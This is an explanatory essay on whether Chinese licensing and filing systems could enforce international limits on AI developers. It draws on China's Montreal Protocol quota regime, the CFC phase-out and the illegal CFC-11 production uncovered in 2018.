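# Chinese State Licensing as a Means of Enforcing International Limits on AI Companies

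## How an international limit reaches a Chinese company

An international limit is a restriction that a state agrees to with other states and must then apply to its own firms. China joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1991, and its environment ministry gives producers licences that cap how much they may make each year. China also requires companies to submit public generative AI services, such as chatbots, to its internet regulator before launch. This requirement does not come from a treaty and mainly addresses the content that the services produce. If governments one day agreed to limit the training or release of powerful AI models, China would need a way to make its laboratories comply, and these two systems are the obvious ones to build on.

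The Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE) issues the ozone licences and supervises the firms that hold them. Its predecessors were SEPA, until 2008, and then MEP, until 2018. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and runs the filing systems for algorithms and for generative AI. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses foreign trade, including trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and exports of restricted technology. The main Chinese AI developers are the internet groups Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, the phone maker Xiaomi, and the younger, specialist AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

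A treaty binds governments, so its limits have to be put into domestic law before they bind a chemical plant or an AI laboratory. Governments agree on a limit, and each state writes it into a domestic rule. An agency then applies the rule by licensing particular firms, inspectors check what the firms do, and penalties have to outweigh what a firm gains from a breach. If one of these steps fails, the company can carry on as before while its government remains bound by the treaty.

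### What the agreement has to settle

An agreement has to specify something officials can count and set how much of it each country may have. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) does this with lists of chemicals. In the UN Environment Programme's text of *Article 1*, a "controlled substance" is a chemical on one of those lists, whether alone or in a mixture. The term does not cover a chemical already inside a manufactured product, unless the product is merely a container for carrying or storing it.

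The treaty limits two national totals, production and consumption. Production is the amount made, minus the amount destroyed by approved methods and minus the amount entirely used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Consumption then follows from a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country's factories make 100 tonnes of a controlled substance, turn 20 of them into other chemicals and destroy 5. The treaty counts its production as 75 tonnes. If the country also imports 10 tonnes and exports 25, its consumption is 60. (This example leaves out the treaty's weighting of each chemical by the harm it does to ozone.) A government can work out consumption from factory and customs records without visiting every workshop that buys the chemical. The exemption for feedstock, the material turned into other chemicals, is harder to police because whether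 a tonne counts depends on how it is later used.

Developing countries follow a later timetable. UNEP's text of *Article 5* says that a developing country could delay the original controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the first group of listed chemicals. That group includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and foams. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries by 2010. Article 5 also limits developing countries' annual consumption of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. The ceiling was set from 2013 at average consumption in 2009 and 2010, and fell to 90 per cent of that level from 2015, 65 per cent from 2020 and 32.5 per cent from 2025. It falls to zero in 2030, apart from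 a small allowance for servicing old equipment and a few other uses. Production follows the same steps.

Industrialised countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which helps firms in developing countries change their equipment and processes. China has received the largest share of this money. Under Article 5 of the treaty, the ability of developing countries to meet their obligations "will depend upon" effective financial co-operation and transfer of technology. If a developing country cannot comply because the help is inadequate, it may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

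An AI agreement would need a countable unit in place of the tonne, perhaps the amount of computing used to train a model. China has not yet accepted such a limit, so its regulators have no international limit to apply to AI companies.

### From the domestic rule to the penalty

The domestic rule has to place the duty on companies and make an agency responsible. For ozone, that rule is the *消耗臭氧层物质管理条例* (2010), in English the *Regulations on Administration of Ozone-Depleting Substances (Revised in 2023)*, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Its first article lists fulfilling the Montreal Protocol among its purposes. MEE drafts a national plan to carry out the treaty, and the State Council approves it. MEE then consults other ministries and announces a national total each year for production, use, imports and exports. Yang adds that MEE typically bans new production capacity a couple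 of years before the treaty freezes a chemical, so that firms do not build plants they will soon have to close.

Licences divide the national total among named companies. Under the State Council's regulation, a firm applies by 31 October for the following year, and MEE decides by 20 December based on the total available and the firm's record. The licence states the chemical, the permitted purpose, the quantity and how long it is valid. The purpose matters because of the feedstock exemption. A firm can stay within its tonnage and still break the rules by selling for a use its licence does not cover. Applicants normally need a history of lawful production or use, which keeps newcomers out of a trade the state intends to close.

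Imports and exports involve more agencies. A trader first needs a quota and an approval slip from an office that MEE, MOFCOM and customs run together, then a trade licence under MOFCOM's rules, and finally customs clearance. UNEP's list of illegal trade cases includes a shipment stopped at this last step. In September 2021 a company in Tacheng, Xinjiang, sent 149.6 kilograms of the refrigerant HCFC-22 towards Kazakhstan without an export licence. Urumqi customs intercepted the goods and handed the case to its anti-smuggling department.

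Inspectors must check that licensed firms stay within their quotas and find firms that have no licence. Paperwork helps much more with the first job, because MEE already knows where licensed firms are and what they have reported. The regulation lets inspectors demand documents, enter premises, order a firm to stop, and seize chemicals and equipment. Large producers and users must install automatic monitors and connect them to the environmental authorities' systems. Local governments carry out much of this work, so the regulation lets a higher authority take over a case that a local one has neglected.

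The penalties vary widely by type of breach. Production without a licence brings a fine of 1 to 5 million yuan, confiscation, and demolition of the equipment. The maximum fine was 1 million yuan until an amendment took effect in March 2024, according to *China Issues Amended Regulation to Strengthen Its HFC Phasedown* (2024), by the environmental law group IGSD. A licensed firm that exceeds its quota pays 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in serious cases, and may lose its licence. A seller or repair business that fails to file its details with the authorities pays 5,000 to 20,000 yuan. Officials who ignore violations face discipline and, in grave cases, prosecution.

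### Licence, quota and filing

That difference in fines reflects a distinction that runs through Chinese administrative law. Article 2 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) defines a licence (*xuke*) as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an authority grants after examining an application. Carrying out the activity without a licence is unlawful, and Article 81 obliges the authorities to stop it. An agency must normally decide on an application within 20 working days, which can be extended by 10. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to seek review or go to court. After issuing a licence, it may inspect the holder's records, sites and products.

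A quota (*pei'e*) is an amount, and in a quota licence it sets how much of the permitted activity the licence covers. Most Chinese licences have no quota. The Licensing Law deals with quotas only briefly, in Article 57, which covers licences that are limited in number. These are granted first come, first served unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Under the ozone regulation, MEE instead allocates quotas by past performance.

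A filing (*bei'an*) is in principle much weaker. Trial rules from the General Office of the Heilongjiang Provincial People's Government, *黑龙江省行政备案管理办法（试行）* (2025), define filing as an agency receiving materials about an activity, keeping them, and using them as a basis for supervision. The legal scholar Wang (2023) argues in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of filing in practice, that filing is at its core a duty to supply information and does not forbid anyone to act. Some filings come before the activity and others after it. When the Nanjing Municipal Government replaced certain business approvals with filing, it told departments to process the papers on the spot and barred them from refusing. Departments could only ask a firm to complete or correct its documents.

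In practice, filing can work like licensing. Wang counted about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filing, and found that the concept still lacked clear rules. One known abuse is "licence-like filing", his term for officials using the procedure to grant or withhold permission. A 2022 notice from the Guangxi Zhuang Autonomous Region People's Government, *关于印发行政许可事项清单的通知*, treats this as disguised licensing and orders departments to eliminate it. Under the notice, which carries out a State Council circular on licence lists, the test is whether a person must apply and obtain approval before acting, whatever the agency calls the procedure. The notice does not bind the CAC, but its test is useful, and observers disagree about whether the CAC's generative AI filing would count as licensing under it.

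The distinction also determines who could create a new control. Under Articles 14 to 17 of the Licensing Law, only a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision can create a national licence. Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers to create licences, and ministries can only fill in the details of existing ones. A filing requirement is easier to create, and under Heilongjiang's rules a government rule is enough. A Chinese quota licence for AI training would therefore need action above the level of the CAC. This might not take long, because the State Council can create a licence by decision where necessary and turn it into a regulation afterwards.

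### Three views of whether it could work for AI

Few authors have asked directly whether Chinese licensing could enforce an international limit on AI companies. The three views below combine findings from separate writing on ozone and on AI filing. Yang, for instance, writes about chemicals and does not discuss AI, while *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, examines AI filing but not the ozone treaty.

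One view is that the Chinese state has already shown it can enforce international limits on companies, and that an AI agreement would use systems it already has. Yang credits China with a strong compliance record, including ending CFC production and use by 2010 through a quota-based system. On AI, Bit Wise finds that regulators gain access to public generative AI products before launch and can keep them offline if the results do not satisfy them. The article suggests that if this amounts to a licensing system, it could become a stronger tool for governing future risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

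Licences control only the firms and acts they cover. Small producers illegally made the banned chemical CFC-11, which foam manufacturers used, and Yang concludes that quotas and registration proved vulnerable without robust monitoring or outside oversight. Bit Wise describes an AI filing system aimed at services open to the public, though exactly what it covers is unclear. The news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which academic institutions had developed 60. Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions may never have tried to file because they never meant to put their models online. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use might likewise not have to file.

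The remaining view emphasizes what Beijing wants. Yang describes China's ozone policy as following the country's own development strategy as well as the treaty, with officials working alongside industry to protect exports and hold down costs. The same officials cracked down quickly once the CFC-11 emissions became an international embarrassment. In AI, Bit Wise reports that Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing of large models and reduce the cost to companies. Neither writer claims that political will decides everything. But if an agency can tighten or relax its controls as priorities change, the wording of a licence may matter less than whether China's leaders think the limit behind it serves their interests.

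## Why the CFC phase-out suggests that Chinese licences can enforce a treaty

By 1996 China was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals. By 2007 it had shut nearly all of its CFC plants, two and a half years before the Montreal Protocol required it to. The government did this largely by telling each producer how much it could make each year. A state that can divide a treaty limit among profitable companies and lower it to zero might also be able to enforce a limit on AI training.

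The phase-out started badly, and the early failure helps to show which parts of the system mattered. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) gives the fullest account of those years, drawing on Zhao's interviews with officials, scientists and factory managers, mostly in 1997.

### The first attempt, 1991 to 1996

China would not join the Montreal Protocol until it had secured money. In the late 1980s its ministries disagreed about whether to join. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that plants would close, and the State Planning Commission thought China could not afford the substitutes. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join. The treaty bars members from trading controlled substances, and goods containing them, with countries outside it, so China stood to lose export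 markets for refrigerators made with CFCs if it stayed out. The ministries eventually agreed to sign only if the treaty promised financial and technical help. China and India lobbied for a fund, the parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, and China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991.

The government then built the institutions that the Fund expected of its recipients. Yang describes a National Leading Group for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, headed by the environment agency, with liaison officers from 17 ministries and national agencies. A Project Management Office inside the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA), which became SEPA in 1998, handled the daily work. NEPA also drafted the national phase-out plan, known as the country programme. The State Council approved it in January 1993, and the Fund's Executive Committee did so two months later.

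China missed the voluntary targets it had set for 1996 in this plan. According to Zhao and Ortolano, production was 94 per cent above target and consumption 65 per cent above. Agencies had issued about 30 policies and regulations on these chemicals, but most were circulars (*tongzhi*), the lowest rank in China's hierarchy of rules. The circulars were vague and generally had no penalties. Most restricted new enterprises and exempted existing ones.

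NEPA had also excluded local environmental protection bureaus, which normally enforce national environmental rules in China, so it had no one to check on factories. NEPA said that leaving them out simplified procedures, though some bureau officials suspected that it wanted to control the Fund's money. It relied for its figures on industrial ministries, which often reported late and had a reason to overstate consumption, since higher figures could bring their sectors larger grants.

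From February 1997, NEPA had the bureaus collect data, inspect firms to check what they had reported, and manage some projects. The agency could also compare the bureaus' figures with the ministries' returns. SEPA then introduced production quotas and a new way of paying for closures, first for halons, the chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and then for CFCs.

The results improved quickly. In 1999 CFC consumption was about 17 per cent below the level at which the treaty froze it, and CFC production was slightly below its own limit. Halon production and consumption were both about 44 per cent below their 1995 to 1997 averages. Zhao and Ortolano link much of the fall to quotas and bidding. Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to say how much the quotas achieved alone. But the same government had tried using only circulars a few years earlier and failed.

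### How the 1999 plan closed the CFC plants

In its early years the Fund paid for Chinese projects one company at a time. If one plant took a grant and closed while a competitor expanded, national output might not fall. The World Bank (2014), which managed these projects on the Fund's behalf, describes the method as slow and costly, and says it gave no control over production and consumption at the national level. From 1997 the Bank ran a project that dealt with whole sectors, including CFC production.

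edie, an environmental news service, reported the main terms for CFC producers. The grant was US$150 million, and in return China would close all of its CFC plants over ten years. The deal also provided training for every local environmental protection body, which addressed one of the failures of the early 1990s. The Bank's project as a whole eventually covered ten sectors, ran until 2013 and received US$440 million from the Fund.

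The plan lowered the national ceiling on CFC production every year. The ceiling had to stay within the treaty's limits, which included a freeze from 1999, a 50 per cent cut by 2005 and an end to production by 2010. The government divided each year's total into quotas for individual producers, which they could sell to other CFC makers or back to the government. Sales between producers did not change the national ceiling, and they allowed a producer leaving the business early to earn some money from its quota.

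SEPA distributed some of the Fund's money by auction. Zhao and Ortolano describe the halon auctions, in which a firm could offer each year to close all or part of a production line and name its price in yuan per kilogram, weighted by how much ozone the chemical destroys. SEPA accepted offers starting with the lowest price until the year's money ran out.

Suppose SEPA had 30 million yuan to spend and three firms each offered to close 1,000 weighted tonnes of production, at 10, 15 and 25 yuan per kilogram. SEPA would accept the first two bids, for 10 million and 15 million yuan. The remaining 5 million would be too little for the third firm, which could bid again the next year. A firm that asked for much more than its real costs risked getting nothing. Zhao and Ortolano found that halon and CFC projects under the new system finished on time, whereas the earlier company projects had typically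 run late.

China could draw a sector's money each year only if it met the annual reduction target in the sector's plan. This gave SEPA a strong reason to watch every producer. Cheating by one plant had spoiled only one project under the old grants, but the Fund was now paying for a national total, so a large breach could put the next payment to the whole sector at risk. The World Bank says that monitoring systems under each sector plan verified the changeover to substitutes, and that the project certified the dismantling of old equipment.

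*The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) concluded that such funds should keep paying a country only while it can show that it complies. *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries* (Zhao 2005) found that the sector approach was much more effective than single projects at changing how both government and industry behaved.

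China closed factories well ahead of the deadline. According to a July 2007 UN release carried by Global Policy Forum, Chinese authorities had already shut 31 factories making CFCs or halons. UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out in China* records that officials met in Changshu, Jiangsu province, on 1 July 2007 to mark the end of the phase-out. The World Bank says that China closed its last six CFC plants that day, while the UN release counted five of the six. Some production continued for medical inhalers. The Bank credits its project with ending more than 100,000 tonnes of production across all the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered. It was assessing a project it had managed, but Zhao's research supports the same general picture up to the mid-2000s.

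### Quotas before the 2010 regulation

SEPA started this system without the detailed legal basis that MEE has today. The State Council issued its ozone regulation only in 2010, after ordinary CFC production had ended. The environment agency set the first CFC quotas through notices. A 2000 revision of the Air Pollution Prevention and Control Law then gave the quotas a statutory basis by requiring producers and importers to keep to quotas that government departments had approved. Even the final ban came as an order, which cited the Montreal Protocol and China's national plans for ending production, according to the news site Oneindia (2007).

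China's own description of its legal system begins later, with the 2010 regulation. The *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the government submitted and UNEP circulated to the treaty's members, names that regulation and its supporting rules as the legal framework for meeting China's phase-out goals.

China was able to control its CFC producers before it had a complete regulation, which gives the optimistic case some support. It could do so because the agency in charge had the State Council's backing and money to distribute. An AI regulator could not simply copy this, because the Administrative Licensing Law now limits who may create a licence, and those limits bind the CAC. SEPA had already been issuing CFC quotas for five years when that law took effect in July 2004.

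### The same method on newer chemicals

After HCFCs, industry moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol now limits both HCFCs and HFCs, and China controls them much as it controlled CFCs.

In 2013 the Fund again tied its money to closures, agreeing to pay up to US$385 million to end China's HCFC production by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reported that the first instalment was US$95 million over four years and that China made 92 per cent of the HCFCs produced by developing countries. The Fund would verify progress before it paid more, according to a UN release reposted by Pick-upau (2013), a Brazilian environmental group. China also agreed that plants taking the money would not switch to making HCFCs for feedstock, a use the treaty exempts.

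A separate agreement on HCFC use went further by making the licensing system a condition of payment. The text published by UNEP required China to confirm that it had an enforceable national system of licences and quotas that could keep it within the treaty's schedule. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) says that China then kept to a consumption limit of 16,979 weighted tonnes in 2015, which was stricter than the treaty required.

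For HFCs, too, MEE began with new factories. Yang cites a notice strictly controlling new HFC production projects, which MEE was explaining to the public by January 2022, two years before the treaty's HFC freeze for China began. Trade controls also started before the freeze. China accepted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the treaty, in June 2021, and the amendment took effect for China that September. Each party then had three months to set up import and export licensing. UNEP's *China implements HFC import and export licensing system* describes how MEE, MOFCOM and the customs service did this by adding HFCs to the electronic system they already ran for ozone-depleting chemicals. A state with a working licence system can apparently extend it to a new substance in months.

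Customs can stop a shipment, though the penalty may be trivial. In one case on the treaty secretariat's list, a company disguised the name of the goods it was exporting. According to UNEP, Chinese customs treated this as smuggling and confiscated the goods, but fined the company only 700 yuan.

MEE has issued yearly HFC production quotas since 2024. In April 2025 it announced a national plan for implementing the treaty up to 2030, and the plan took effect immediately. Enviliance's *China launches national implementation plan on fulfilling the Montreal Protocol* lists production and use quotas among the plan's measures. The plan follows the treaty's timetable for HCFCs and cuts HFC production and use by 10 per cent by 2029.

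The plan also covers companies that buy and sell these chemicals. Climate Cooperation China reports that only registered users with a quota or a proper filing may buy them for controlled uses. Online marketplaces must block unauthorised sales. Officials learn from the filings who is handling the chemicals further down the supply chain, while quotas limit how much reaches the market.

China also reduces demand by banning products that use these chemicals. Since January 2026, manufacturers may no longer make household refrigerators and freezers that use HFC refrigerants, according to the Chinese news site Dahe (2025). In 2030 the ban will extend to household appliances that use HCFC refrigerants. If fewer factories need a chemical, fewer have a reason to buy it illegally when the quota shrinks.

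Local environmental and industrial agencies support all of this with regular visits and unannounced spot checks, according to Yang. In September 2025 a Chinese official told China Daily that the authorities had also run special inspections in key industries and given some regions individual help with enforcement. These are the government's own claims, and they do not show how many violations the inspectors missed.

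### From a national ceiling to one factory

CHEAA, the household appliance industry association, has published the national quotas for 2026. They allow 151,411 tonnes of HCFC production, down about 7 per cent from 163,573 in 2025. HCFC-22, an older air-conditioning refrigerant, accounts for 146,063 tonnes of this. The quota for HCFC-141b, which manufacturers used for making insulating foam, has fallen to zero.

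The HCFC-22 figure can be traced back to the treaty. ChemRadar, a chemical compliance service, gives China's baseline for HCFC production as 29,100 tonnes. This is a weighted figure, with CFC-11 counting as 1. The treaty's present limit of 32.5 per cent leaves

29,100 × 0.325 ≈ 9,460 weighted tonnes.

HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055 in the treaty's annex, so the 2026 quota for it comes to

146,063 × 0.055 ≈ 8,030 weighted tonnes.

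That is within the ceiling and leaves some room for the other HCFCs. MEE then divides the 146,063 tonnes among the producers.

A hypothetical company whose record entitled it to a tenth of the national quota could make about 14,606 tonnes of HCFC-22 under its 2026 licence. If MEE cut the quota by 10 per cent the following year and left the shares alone, the company could make about 13,146 tonnes. It would learn the new limit before the year began and could plan its output accordingly. An inspector visiting the factory could compare its production records, stocks and sales with a single number.

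The HFC quota looks less impressive at first, because it is rising. MEE set it at 797,845 tonnes for 2026, an increase of 5,963 tonnes. According to CHEAA, prices had climbed through 2024 and 2025, and a larger quota for HFC-32, the main refrigerant in Chinese home air conditioners, was meant to relieve manufacturers. A sceptic might conclude that the regulator gave way to industry.

But the treaty measures HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the mix of chemicals has changed. MEE allowed more HFC-134a, HFC-245fa and HFC-32, and it cut HFC-143a and HFC-227ea, which warm the climate far more per tonne. By the weights in the treaty's annex, the changes that CHEAA lists add about 1.15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is less than 0.1% of China's production baseline, which ChemRadar puts at 1.853 billion tonnes. MEE seems to have helped the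 appliance makers with almost no effect on the quantity that the treaty limits. A well-chosen unit lets a regulator adjust individual permits without exceeding the national total, and a limit on AI training would need such a unit for officials to do the same.

### Why the quotas held

The government concentrated on a small group of companies. Yang reports that China has consolidated the production of ozone-depleting chemicals into around 50 companies, which face strict quotas and frequent inspections. These chemicals have far more users. Zhao and Ortolano counted more than 1,000 small foam makers that had received no money from the Fund, many of which did not know that the Fund or the CFC rules existed. Production quotas spared officials much of the work of supervising such firms, because a foam maker cannot use a chemical that nobody sells. This protection failed when illegal producers later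 supplied CFC-11 to foam makers. The comparison with AI is attractive partly because China also has only a few laboratories that train the most capable models.

Production was also easy to quantify. A CFC plant turns known raw materials into a product that it has to store and ship by the tonne, so its output appears in several sets of records that an inspector can compare.

CFC users had alternatives. In 1993, at the request of refrigerator makers, China introduced an environmental label for models with little or no CFC. Some makers wanted the label so they could sell in Europe, and many more expected it to help their sales at home. By July 1998, China had fewer than 40 refrigerator manufacturers, and 27 of them had earned the label. Much of the industry was therefore moving away from CFCs before the quotas began to shrink.

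China was slow to accept limits on the pesticide methyl bromide, which was hard to replace. Chinese farmers used it widely, and the alternatives tended to work only on particular crops and pests. SEPA wanted China to accept the treaty amendment that controlled it, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly were opposed. China had still not ratified the amendment when Zhao and Ortolano were writing, more than a decade after the other parties had agreed on it, though China did ratify it later. China's record on CFCs is good partly because it waited before accepting limits it expected to find difficult.

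The Fund's money lowered the cost of compliance for companies, and the conditions attached to it meant that outsiders reviewed the results each year. In 1996 the Chinese government said that it would meet the treaty's requirements provided that "sufficient funds are made available" and that it received the technology it needed.

The environment agency, NEPA, stood to gain from making the system work. Several larger ministries had wanted to run the programme and argued that NEPA lacked experience. After the State Council chose NEPA, the agency could prove them wrong and win control over other environmental treaties by making the programme succeed. The Project Management Office gained equipment, foreign travel and the power to allocate grants. By 1999 it had more than 40 staff, when the whole agency, by then called SEPA, had about 200. Zhao and Ortolano conclude that a treaty is more likely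 to work when the agency responsible for it benefits from its success. The drafters of an AI agreement would have reason to ask whether the CAC, or any other body that might issue the licences, would benefit in the same way.

### Whether paid closures were an easy test

A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that the CFC phase-out is much evidence about AI. On this view, foreign governments paid China to close ageing chemical plants that were going to close anyway. Companies therefore had little reason to resist, and the licences only recorded a decline that would have happened without them.

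Most of the Chinese enterprises that made ozone-depleting chemicals had only just opened when ministries were debating the treaty in the late 1980s, so their plants were not ageing. This is one reason why the Ministry of Chemical Industry was so alarmed. The World Bank says that China's consumption grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, and that production was becoming more profitable. Demand from abroad was also rising, since factories in industrialised countries had stopped making CFCs and halons and buyers in South-East Asia were turning to China. The quotas stopped an industry that would probably have kept growing.

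The point about money is harder to answer. The Fund paid the extra cost of the phase-out, meaning whatever the change cost beyond what firms would have spent anyway to provide the same service. Companies in an auction could name the price they would accept to close. This was much less painful than an order to stop without compensation.

Still, some firms had to comply without being paid. Foam companies that had moved from Hong Kong to Guangzhou in the early 1990s could not apply to the Fund because they were foreign-owned, yet the local environmental bureaus required them to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals too. Grants alone also did not secure compliance. China had been receiving the Fund's money for several years when it missed its 1996 targets, and production came under control only after the government added a national ceiling, quotas for each producer and local inspectors.

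The HCFC phase-out is a somewhat harder test, because the industry is large and many other countries depend on it. The World Bank (2013) reported that other developing countries consumed nearly half of China's HCFC output, so cuts in Chinese production also helped them meet their own limits. China has kept reducing its quotas for these chemicals more than a decade after the first payments. But the Fund is helping to pay for these cuts too, so the record still does not show how China would treat a valuable industry that had to accept an international limit at its own expense. An AI agreement could put China's AI laboratories in that position, unless other governments offered something in return.

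## Why illegal CFC-11 production suggests that licences can fail

A few years after quotas closed China's licensed CFC plants, producers in eastern China were making thousands of tonnes of CFC-11, a banned chemical, each year. They held no licences and reported nothing, so the quota system had no record of them. The environment ministry ordered a nationwide search only in 2018, after foreign scientists had measured the gas in the air and an environmental group had found companies using it. This episode is the best evidence for people who doubt that licences could hold AI companies to an international limit.

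### How scientists found the emissions

Manufacturers used CFC-11 as a blowing agent, a substance that fills rigid polyurethane foam with small bubbles. The gas stays in the atmosphere for decades, until sunlight breaks it down at high altitude. Scientists know roughly how fast this happens, so they can estimate how much the world emits in a year:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

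Suppose sunlight destroys 95,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year, but the total in the air falls by only 25,000 tonnes. Factories, old foams and old equipment must have released 70,000 tonnes that year.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated emissions from air samples taken at remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The team calculated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. Emissions had therefore risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

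Other measurements pointed to a new source in Asia. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as it would if emissions had risen in the north. The Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

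The team thought leaks from old foam and equipment were unlikely to explain the rise in emissions. These still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and it leaks out slowly. If the reported production figures were right, the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. The team was less sure about the size of the increase, because air movements at high altitude had changed during the same period. Detailed climate models suggested that the true rise might be as much as 50 per cent smaller, but even 6,500 extra tonnes a year would have been hard to explain without new production.

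Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the location of the emissions using data from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, CFC-11 spiked at these stations when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia gave readings consistent with falling emissions in their own regions. The scientists then used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and work out where the gas must have started, as they explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

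They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus about 3,000 tonnes. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that all four of the team's atmospheric models showed the largest changes in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the rest, and Yang notes that few monitoring stations cover the other parts of Asia, Africa and South America.

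### Why foam makers went back to a banned chemical

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, looked for the companies using CFC-11. It contacted 25 Chinese makers of foam and foam ingredients through online trading platforms, and 21 replied. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had said they used CFC-11, and that executives called this common practice. According to Yang, the investigators bought chemical samples online and tested them. For a follow-up report, *Tip of the Iceberg*, independent laboratories confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples that companies from the first investigation had provided.

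This was not a random sample, so 18 out of 21 is a poor guide to the whole industry. EIA also estimated that national emissions averaged between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. Yang points out that this falls within the range Montzka's team had calculated for the unexplained global increase. EIA's figure is higher than the central estimate for eastern China, but it covers the whole country.

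The companies had a commercial motive for using CFC-11. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, an article on a refrigeration news site, reports that one company told EIA the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, cost about 1,000 yuan a tonne more and worked less well. EIA thought government policy had widened the price gap. China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012. The phase-out of HCFC-141b under the Montreal Protocol began the next year, and the chemical became more expensive. If EIA is right, the treaty's limit on HCFC-141b helped create a market for CFC-11, which the treaty had already banned.

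The fines did little to offset the savings from using CFC-11. Before the recent amendment, they ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan. Local inspectors in Shandong had caught one company that made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012. The highest possible fine came to about 907 yuan for each tonne it made, less than a buyer could save by choosing CFC-11 over HCFC-141b.

MEE also had too many foam makers to watch closely. Most were small or medium-sized firms, and Yang thinks supervising them as strictly as the 50 or so licensed producers would not have been cost-effective. This mattered little until underground producers began selling CFC-11, which gave the foam makers both a supplier and a reason to buy.

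### How the blends got past inspectors

Manufacturers make rigid foam by mixing two liquids, which the trade calls the black agent and the white agent. The white agent is a blend of polyol, one of the foam's main ingredients, and other chemicals, including the blowing agent. Companies called system houses prepare these blends and sell them to foam makers. An inspector has to test a drum of white agent to learn whether its blowing agent is CFC-11 or the legal HCFC-141b.

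According to Yang, Chinese inspectors had neither the procedures nor the equipment to look for a chemical that the country had supposedly given up. One seller told EIA that CFC-11 mixed into white agent could be exported without a licence and that nobody could test for it. Another company's representative said that firms could export such blends by labelling them as HCFC-141b.

One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical just for show. A representative of another said that local environmental officers telephoned before municipal inspections and told the factory to shut down. Other people in the trade described producers who moved their equipment frequently to avoid discovery. EIA could not check all the accounts it heard, but they suggest why routine inspections found so little.

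Yang also attributes the failure to surprise, since regulators did not expect CFC-11 to return. Surprise cannot fully explain it, because some officials knew about the illegal production. Caixin reports that the government counted 14 cases between 2010 and the first half of 2018. In 2017 Shao Changying, the head of compliance at Shandong's environmental protection office, wrote in a Chinese polyurethane journal that many companies in the province had illegally bought or used CFC-11. He blamed cheap production and the low risk of punishment. Shandong was one of the two provinces that later stood out in the atmospheric data. Shao's article appeared a year before Montzka's paper, but local knowledge of the problem had not led to a national search.

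### From denial to prosecution

In June and early July 2018, EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of companies. It then handed out its report at a meeting of the treaty's members in Vienna. In its statement to the meeting, EIA referred only to ten provinces "in one country", but attendees could see from the report which country it meant.

China's delegates rejected the accusation. Yang, who attended, reports that the authorities had followed up on 19 companies. They had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one, and were still investigating the other nine. The delegation accused EIA of using unreliable sources and illegal methods. It was more respectful towards Montzka's paper, though it suggested that scientists could warn governments informally before publishing. Other countries pressed for answers, and Japan said that it might be difficult to keep supporting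 the Multilateral Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11.

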